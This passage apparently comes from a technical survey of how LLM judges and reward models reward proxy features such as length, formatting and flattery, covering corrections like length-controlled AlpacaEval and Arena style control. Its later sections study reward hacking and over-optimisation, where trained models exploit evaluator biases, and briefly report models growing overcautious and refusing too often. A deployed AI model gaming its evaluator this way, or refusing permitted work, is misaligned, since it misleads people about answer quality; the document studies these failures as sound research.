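A pass isn't strong evidence for any single explanation, either. If the edits moved the scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both checks, and a tiny change in the right direction counts as much as a large one. Requiring explanations to pass in both directions does help with the problem that RATE addresses. A rewriter that tidies every text would tend to raise the score in both cases, which makes the first check easier to pass but the second one harder.

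In one of the printed examples, the rewrites changed more than the feature being tested. The question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favours answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but also made the answer clearer and more accurate. In the opposite test, the rewriter moved the direct statement to the end of the higher-scoring answer and also reworded the explanation about wings and muscles. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. Two LLM graders had given the rewrites in this study average marks above nine out of ten for changing only the intended feature.

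Edits can also test explanations based on rubric ratings, and Bhat and Varma did this by damaging one trait of a text at a time. A researcher might shuffle the sentences of a well-organised summary. If coherence has a weight of 0.4 in the regression and the judge lowers its coherence rating by two points, the overall score should fall by 0.8. But Bhat and Varma's results show that the score may not change. The regression only relates some of the judge's outputs to others, so it can fit just as well when the judge fails to detect the shuffling and leaves both the coherence rating and the overall score unchanged.

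A halo effect makes this harder to detect without edits, because a low mark for coherence may reflect another fault. After Sunkavalli adjusted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's harshness, the LLM judges' ratings of different traits still correlated at 0.26 on average, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Among human raters, the correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.26.

### A large effect on a small part of the scores

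An effect found by editing establishes that the score depends on a feature. It doesn't tell us how much of the ordinary variation in scores the feature accounts for, because that also depends on how much the feature varies from answer to answer. If a feature is either present or absent, and is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, its share of the variance is

$$\frac{(\text{effect})^2 \times p(1-p)}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

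where $p$ is the proportion of answers that have it. Suppose that flattering the user adds a full point to a score, and that scores have a standard deviation of two points. If half of the answers contain flattery, it accounts for 6% of the variance. If only one in a hundred does, it accounts for 0.25%, although the edit has exactly the same effect. Length could matter more while looking less important in an experiment. If each extra word adds 0.002 points, padding an answer with 100 words raises its score by only 0.2. But if the lengths of ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 300 words, length accounts for 9% of the variance.

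Preference rates like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues are even less informative about the size of the proxy part, since they record only which version won. A reward model could score the padded version higher in 90% of pairs, but by only a hundredth of a point each time. To estimate the size of the proxy part, a researcher needs the average change in score and a measure of how common the feature is in a sample of ordinary answers. A feature that is rare in that sample will contribute little to $R_s$, even though a model trained against the evaluator could learn to use it in every answer.

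## Checks of the two parts against correctness and human preference

A researcher can test whether an evaluator's response to length is worth keeping by removing the effect of length from the scores and checking whether they then agree more or less with a criterion. Two leaderboards introduced such corrections in 2024, and researchers have since tried similar ones on reward models and individual judgements.

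### Leaderboards that adjust for length

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The developers didn't adjust for length at first, because they had found that people's preferences were similar to the judge's. But a chatbot could raise its win rate a lot just by writing more. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when researchers told it to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

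*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for this with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{chatbot beats baseline}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi d\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $d$ reflects how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so an extra hundred words matters less when the answer is already much longer than the baseline's. Each chatbot has its own $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's,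 rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

The researchers checked the correction against Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with that ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement may be due to chance. The test also compared rankings of whole models, where errors in single verdicts largely average out.

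When a chatbot's answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression can't show whether the chatbot wins because its answers are better or because they are longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where necessary.

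A developer could also try to exploit the correction by cutting answers short whenever the chatbot does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would discount them. To prevent this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* adds a small penalty on $\phi$, so that the regression attributes wins and losses to the chatbot first. Length-controlled win rates remain in use, for example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026).

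Chatbot Arena's style control works in much the same way, except that the verdicts come from people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Each $\beta$ is the strength of a model, and $f_k$ is an answer's length or its number of headers, lists or bold phrases. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

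In LMSYS's 2024 regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each formatting feature. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from their overlap with length. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS had no independent measure to show that the new ranking was better. They noted that longer answers may really be better, for instance when they include the reasoning, and hoped to run randomised trials.

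Style control was still in use in 2026. In the forum thread *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti noticed that a model from the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, and a member of staff added it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site doesn't use the adjustment everywhere. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary formula for search-based answers because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases in votes from converted one-to-one chats, where the voter had already been talking to a model. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies.

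### Subtracting a length trend from reward scores

Subtracting a smooth length curve from a reward model's scores, as Lamparth and colleagues did in their test, needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that fits each point of the curve by giving more weight to answers of similar length. Their method treats the whole length trend as bias, which in the lens model means assuming that $G R_e$ is zero for length.

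Shinoda and colleagues tested this method on two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX, along with two alternatives. The first subtracts 0.001 points per character. The second, their own method, finds neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the question's wording. It then holds those neurons at their median values.

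In one example, two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. The first is long, has phrases in bold and cites a made-up "autumn hormone", while the second is short and correct. FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. With the neurons held fixed, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

The table shows how often each reward model chose the right answer on RM-Bench, which balances style against correctness. "Richer" means longer or more heavily formatted.

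| Reward model | Correction | Right answer richer | Same style | Wrong answer richer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Curve subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Neurons fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
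| FsfairX | Curve subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The "same style" column is good evidence that the residual has some validity. Style can't help the uncorrected models there, yet they choose the right answer 71% to 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that accuracy could still come from unlisted features.

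Subtracting the curve removed almost all of the effect of style on GRM's scores. It overcorrected FsfairX, which became much better at identifying right answers in a plain style than in a rich one, although its average accuracy didn't change. Fixing the neurons avoided this overcorrection mainly because it changed very little.

Even a perfect correction for style would raise accuracy only modestly. If style no longer affected the scores, accuracy in all three groups should be close to that in the "same style" group, which is 3.5 points above the average for GRM and 4.4 points above it for FsfairX.

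To see when a correction would help in ordinary use, suppose the accuracies in the table held for a set of pairs that all differ in style. Subtracting the curve would then make FsfairX less accurate if the richer answer were right in more than 51% of pairs. For GRM, the threshold would be 55%. For the length penalty, the thresholds would be 62% for FsfairX and 68% for GRM. In the open preference datasets that Wang and colleagues cite, annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs. With such labels, subtracting the whole curve would make both models worse, while the mild length penalty would usually still help. This agrees with the algebra, in which the best correction usually removes only part of the effect.

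On RewardBench, another test of reward models, subtracting the curve raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1% but lowered GRM's from 89.0% to 88.7%. Before the subtraction, FsfairX was 17 points more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one. GRM's gap was less than one point, so there was hardly any length bias to remove.

Style also affects the choices of larger reward models. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF, a 70-billion-parameter model that had the best RewardBench score in December 2025. On RM-Bench, it chose the right answer 92.8% of the time when that answer had the richer style and 52.4% of the time when the wrong answer did.

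### Discouraging a feature during training

A developer can also try to keep a reward model from learning to follow a feature. Bu and colleagues (2025) penalize any linear correlation between score and length during training. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this misses nonlinear relations. They train a small second network to predict, from the reward model's internal states, which of two answers is longer. They train the reward model both to predict people's choices and to make the second network's task harder.

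The effect was small for length. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for the paper's model, so the share of score variance that length accounted for fell from 28% to 22%. The standard model had learned to favour longer answers even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average.

To test sycophancy with a bias they knew was invalid, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a human preference dataset. Depending on the test, the phrase appeared more often in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones. They measured how often the reward models chose the answer people preferred, both on unaltered pairs and on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase. The table covers the tests in which 80% of the training data contained the phrase.

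| How often the phrase was in the preferred answer | Standard model, unaltered pairs | Standard model, phrase in worse answer | Li and colleagues' model, unaltered pairs | Li and colleagues' model, phrase in worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

When the phrase usually went with the preferred answer, the standard model learned to reward it and lost about seven points on the pairs designed to exploit this, while Li and colleagues' model lost only one. The middle row is less clearly a success, because their model was four points more accurate when the worse answer contained the phrase. A reward model that ignored the phrase should be equally accurate with and without it. Unless those pairs were easier, their model had learned to penalize the phrase, which would be a mistake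 whenever the user is right.

They also planted a preference for formatting by adding pairs in which the bold or list version of an answer counted as better than the plain one. These pairs made up about 2% of the training data, enough to make a standard reward model choose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With their method, both figures were close to 50%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on three parts of RewardBench and fell by 5 on the fourth.

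Simply deleting the planted pairs also removed the preference, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points on all four parts of the benchmark. The drop is odd because the deleted labels contained no information about content. If the right answers in RewardBench tend to have more formatting, removing a preference for formatting would lower accuracy there. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop, as well as some of the gains from Li and colleagues' method.

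### Refitting a judge to human ratings

Instead of removing a feature's effect completely, a researcher with some human ratings can estimate how much of it people share. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with a method called Bridge. It assumes that every answer has an underlying human score $Z_h$, and that the judge's score $Z_l$ depends on that and on a list of features $X$:

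$$Z_l = \beta Z_h + \gamma X$$

If $\gamma$ is positive for a feature, the judge's scores favor that feature more than human scores do. After estimating $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the researcher can invert the formula to predict the human score as $(Z_l - \gamma X)/\beta$.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six LLM judges, using human ratings of about 2,800 answers from BigGen Bench, a set of varied tasks, and human votes on 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. For bold text, $\gamma$ was between 0.25 and 0.77 on the Arena data, so the judges seem to favour it more than voters do. For length, $\gamma$ was negative for every judge, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. It was −0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. They conclude that LLM judges favour brevity more than people do, which would mean that AlpacaEval's correction goes in the wrong direction.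 They suggest that the conflict arises because they compared individual answers, while AlpacaEval compares whole models.

Another explanation is that the formula has no term for noise or for anything else that affects the judge's scores but not people's. Suppose a judge and the voters both add 0.20 points for a certain increase in length, and their residuals have the same spread and a correlation of 0.35. Now take two answers with the same judge score, one of them longer by that amount. The judge's residual must be 0.20 points lower for the longer answer, but the voters' residual will be only $0.35 \times 0.20 = 0.07$ points lower on average, so they still prefer the longer answer by 0.13 points. Bridge would report that the judge undervalues length, although the judge values it as much as the voters do.

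This distortion is greater for a judge that agrees less with people, which would fit the large coefficient for GPT-4.1-nano. But it can't explain the result for bold text. If voters like bold text, as they do in the Compar:IA data, the distortion would push $\gamma$ down, but $\gamma$ is positive. So the evidence that judges overvalue bold text is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue length.

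With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge's corrected scores agreed better with people than the judges' raw scores did. But most of the improvement came from rescaling the scores without using any features. Adding the features clearly improved accuracy only on the Arena data.

Changing the judge's instructions may be an easier way to reweight features, but it can affect another feature more than the intended one. When Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers, its coefficient for headers fell by 0.7, while its coefficient for lists fell by 2.9.

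*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge's written explanation instead of a list of features. It converts the explanation to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a regression that predicts the human rating from those numbers and the judge's score. The table shows the results for two judges, Prometheus and Llama-3.1-8B, on human ratings of summaries and of chatbot answers.

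| Judge | Ratings of | Squared error before | Squared error after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama | Summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Prometheus | Chatbot answers | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Chatbot answers | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

On the summaries, the error fell by about half while the correlation with human ratings stayed the same or dropped. The regression mostly corrected the scale, for example by raising the scores of a judge that was too harsh on everything. That helps in deciding whether a summary deserves a 5 or a 6, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling good summaries from bad ones. With a correlation of only 0.32, always guessing the average rating would have given an error of about 2.9, less than half that of Prometheus's own scores.

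The method did better at catching planted errors. In the Offset Bias dataset, one answer is good and the other is fluent but contains a serious flaw. Llama's separate scores for the two answers picked the good one 61.5% of the time, and the regression raised this to 80.0%. For Prometheus, the figure rose from 64.8% to 78.3%. The judges' explanations apparently contained information about the flaws that their scores did not properly reflect. The regression may also have learned what the flaws in this dataset look like, since it trained on 680 other pairs from the same source.

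On Nectar, where the labels are GPT-4's rankings, the same procedure raised Prometheus's accuracy from 62.5% to 71.1% but lowered Llama's from 64.2% to 63.5%. An improvement on such labels may only mean that the judge has become more like GPT-4.

### When people share the preference

The problem with bold text in the Compar:IA votes arises for any feature that people and judges both like, and it can reverse the result of a correction. Take a judge whose scores correlate with length at 0.80, and suppose that users' votes correlate with length at 0.30 but correctness doesn't correlate with it at all. Suppose also that the judge's residual has a validity of 0.32 when the criterion is correctness and 0.25 when it is votes. (These numbers are invented.)

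| Criterion | Validity of proxy part | Validity of residual | Validity of whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Users' votes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Removing the effect of length raises the judge's validity from 0.19 to 0.32 when measured against correctness, but lowers it from 0.39 to 0.25 when measured against human votes. A researcher who had only the votes would conclude that the correction made the judge worse.

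Maia Polo and colleagues therefore warn that removing a preference that people and judges share can make the judges agree less with people. They see this as a reason to correct judges relative to people, which is sensible for predicting what users will choose. If the aim is to find correct answers, human votes can show that a judge favors bold text more than people do, but not whether people themselves favor it too much.

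In Arena's votes, answers with a very positive tone won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% of the time against negative ones. A cheerful tone doesn't make a calculation correct, though it may help make an answer useful to someone who is anxious. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users make requests such as "Roast me". A regression with one weight per tone can't distinguish an answer that is rude for no reason from one that is rude because the user asked for it.

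The problem also affects the evidence for AlpacaEval's correction. The correction was tested against the ordinary Arena ranking, which has no style control, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* acknowledges that Arena voters may focus on surface features. The corrected ranking's higher correlation with Arena suggests that the judge's preference for length distorted the ranking more than the voters' did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to one based on correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models are aligned.

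The choice of human raters can matter as much as any correction. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026) compared LLM judges' ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. After adjusting for differences in strictness, the researchers found that the seven larger judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those of all eight people. The same judge ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of the three experts alone. The crowd workers' ratings may have been noisier or depended on different features of the summaries.

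The study called a summary hard for a group to rate if the group's ratings were far from those predicted by the summary's overall quality and the raters' strictness. About 23% of the cases were easy for people but hard for the 17 judges. The two groups differed most when rating whether a summary agreed with its source article, where 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people.

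Surface features did little to identify these cases. A regression on features such as word counts, the number of digits and how much the summary shortened the article had an AUC of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. Adding thousands of words and phrases as features raised the AUC to only 0.62. A developer could use such a model to decide which summaries to send to a person, but it would miss many of the difficult ones.

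The study also reports a correlation of 0.15 between how hard people and judges found each case. This correlation comes from residuals, as $C$ does, but it ignores their sign. Both groups can find the same summary hard because one rates it too high and the other too low. $C$ depends on whether the two groups' residuals have the same sign, so the correlation doesn't estimate $C$.

### Estimates of $R_s$, $R_e$, $G$ and $C$

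The data Maia Polo and colleagues used include a judge's score, a human rating and a list of measured features for the same answers, which would be enough to calculate all four quantities. The researchers instead report $\gamma$, which combines the weights that judges and people give to a feature with how well their residuals agree. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.533 is an $R_s$ for length alone, but the lens model also requires measuring how the score's two parts relate to a criterion.

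Shinoda and colleagues' results on RM-Bench allow a rough estimate of how much correctness and style each affect the scores. The estimate assumes that the difference between two scores is the sum of a fixed advantage for the right answer, a fixed advantage for the richer one, and normally distributed noise. The three accuracies for each uncorrected model then determine both advantages. For GRM, being right adds 0.52 standard deviations of the noise and having the richer style adds 0.61. For FsfairX, the figures are 0.63 and 0.60. These values reproduce the accuracies in the table to within about two percentage points.

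| | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| $R_s$ (style only) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| $R_e$ | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Validity of whole score | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Style explains only about 15% of the variance in the score differences, although it gives about as large an advantage as being right. Most of the rest is noise, which in this model means everything other than style and correctness. Even so, the values of $C$ are much higher than the average of 0.17 for human experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. But the tasks aren't comparable, because every pair in RM-Bench has one right and one wrong answer, which makes differences in quality easier to detect than among several good answers.

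RM-Bench's balanced design makes $R_e$ zero and leaves $G$ undefined. To estimate $G$ for ordinary use, a researcher would have to check the correctness of chatbots' normal answers and measure how often the longer or more heavily formatted ones are right.

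## Training against the evaluator, and reward hacking

The values of $R_s$, $R_e$, $G$ and $C$ are all specific to a particular set of answers. Training a model to score higher changes its answers, and an evaluator that ranked the old ones fairly well may rank the new ones badly.

### How training changes validity

Training usually aims for a high average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a given prompt would be

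$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the original model and $r(y)$ is its score. Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis of reward models on this formula. At a $\beta$ of 1, a one-point lead in score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to its rival. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the factor is 148.

Let $t = 1/\beta$ stand for the pressure to score well. Differentiating the average quality of the answers gives

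$$\frac{d\,(\text{average quality})}{dt} = \text{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{score}) = \text{validity} \times \text{SD}(\text{quality}) \times \text{SD}(\text{score})$$

All three factors are calculated on the answers the model writes at that level of pressure. Validity on the original model's answers therefore predicts how quality will change only at the start of training, and later changes depend on validity on the new answers. Once that validity drops below zero, quality falls. The average score still rises, because its derivative is the variance of the scores, which can't be negative.

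If scores and quality followed a joint normal distribution, quality would never fall. More pressure would shift both averages and leave the covariance as it was. The trouble comes from relations that hold among ordinary answers and bend further out. Suppose that an answer of $L$ words gets $0.02L - 0.000025L^2$ points of real quality from its length, while a judge adds 0.01 points per word. (These numbers are invented.)

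| Words | Quality from length | Judge's points for length |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 |
| 600 | 3 | 6 |
| 800 | 0 | 8 |

If most answers have between 100 and 300 words, the judge looks well calibrated, since an extra word at 200 words adds 0.01 points of quality and raises the judge's score by the same amount. With length as the only feature, $G$ is 1. A model trained against this judge will write longer and longer answers. When they all have more than 400 words, $G$ is −1, although the judge hasn't changed.

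Training can also make a rare feature common. In the earlier example, flattery added a full point to the score but appeared in only one answer in a hundred. If flattery is unrelated to everything else in the answers, the formula predicts that it will appear in 60% of them at a $\beta$ of 0.2, and in more than 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A researcher who had left flattery off the list would have seen almost no sign of it in the original residual.

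### Over-optimisation

Length was an early and well-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. Training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. That improvement was measured with preferences simulated by a language model, so the longer answers may have been better, or the language model may also have rated answers higher for being long.

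Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained other reward models on those labels. They optimised answers against the trained reward models, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. With more optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call over-optimisation.

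For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gain is $b$ times $d$. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, the gain peaks at 1.8 points when the KL divergence is about 20. It is back to zero at about 148, and from there on the trained model is worse than the original.

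Some methods train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the original during training, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

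More preference data postpones the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and each time recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

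They also derive a ceiling on the gain. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The ceiling explains why the gains stop, but not why they turn into losses. If a reward model gave every unfamiliar answer an average score, the gains would level off without declining. Real reward models extrapolate, for instance by continuing to add points for extra words in answers far longer than those in their training data.

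Both studies that used a gold model defined quality as that model's score. Their experiments therefore measure the harm from imitating an evaluator imperfectly, but not the harm from any mistakes the evaluator itself makes.

### Subtracting length and getting confidence

A natural response to the growth in length is to take length out of the reward before training. Lamparth and colleagues examine what happens next. They write a reward model's score as

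$$\tilde{r} = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + \tilde{r}_\perp$$

where each $\phi$ is a listed feature and each $g$ is its regression weight. The sum is the proxy part and $\tilde{r}_\perp$ the residual. If $\phi_1$ is length, the correction is to subtract $g_1\phi_1$. On the answers used to estimate the weights, the audit distribution, the corrected score then has a weight of exactly zero on length and the same weights as before on everything else. A check for length bias on those answers will pass by construction.

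The corrected score still rewards the other features, and training will still push the model towards whatever raises that score. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where this changes the model's behaviour on another spurious feature without improving true quality.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the GRPO algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and used four random seeds at each level, for twelve runs in all. They then tested the models on new prompts, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 1,000 open trivia questions from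 TriviaQA, where the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. The table gives the averages over seeds.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
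| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC here measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With the larger penalty of 8, the model wrote shorter answers as intended, but its accuracy on TriviaQA and its AUC both fell. Neither fell when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused the declines. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at a penalty of 8 is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies entirely below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). At a penalty of 4, the changes could be due to chance.

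A plausible mechanism is that dropping a hedge tends to raise both parts of the reward. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.8 points at the higher penalty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

But most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase due to lower accuracy and only 0.04 to higher confidence. A preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why a model would answer fewer trivia questions correctly. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the corrected reward relied on confidence in the trained model's answers. They also didn't check whether the model refused to answer more often.

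The penalty was also harsher than the correction in the formula. The researchers chose its size instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. There was little length bias to remove, since training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, possibly because they capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The higher penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that a test of length won't reveal, but weaker evidence that removing exactly the right amount of length bias would do the same.

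Earlier work suggests the same thing. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal's length penalty to three other models, and GPT-4's ratings of the answers still declined late in training. This time the models had become overcautious and refused too often, though Miao and colleagues showed this only with examples.

The reward model in the GRPO experiment had other exploitable biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested it on rewrites of the same length and found ten attributes that it rewarded but a strong LLM judge disfavored. One was triple spaces between words, which few researchers would have listed as a proxy feature, and another was made-up quotations from named officials.

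### What an audit can't tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that in some cases no test on fixed answers can reveal the problem in advance, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses an artificial world in which each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds up all three, and the developer's correction subtracts length. The three properties are unrelated in the audit answers.

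Suppose four developers have the same reward model, correction and audit answers, and differ only in the model they are about to train. Any statistic they calculate from the audit, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation with true quality, will be the same for all four. But length may correlate positively with quality in one model's answers and negatively in another's.

When the properties are normally distributed, training shifts the average of each property by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Subtracting length from the reward removes the part of that shift due to length. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, this lowers average confidence and average quality by each property's correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. If the correlation is negative, the average rises instead. The table sets $\beta$ to 1. The third row uses 0.1, but the proof works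 with any small positive number in its place.

| Length with confidence | Length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Lamparth and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four corrections led to four different outcomes even though the audit was identical, so a developer cannot predict the outcome from any statistic in the audit.

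In the third row, average confidence falls, so the model exploits confidence less after the correction than it would have without it. This counts as substitution only because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, in either direction. An example closer to the ordinary meaning of the word would have a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, because shorter answers sound surer. Confidence then rises by 0.5 and the bias moves to it, but the audit still can't detect the change.

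A more important limit is that the audit answers must come from a source other than the model in training. If a developer audits that model's own answers and knows $\beta$, she can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained model will be like. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate is unreliable when training favours answers the original model rarely writes. In the flattery example, an audit of 1,000 answers would contain about ten flattering ones, and at a $\beta$ of 0.2 those ten would carry 60% of the weight.

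The theorem also proves only that such cases exist, not that audits are usually uninformative, and there is evidence that they aren't. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised answers against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the outcome for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between good and bad reward models but still miss a bias that has moved.

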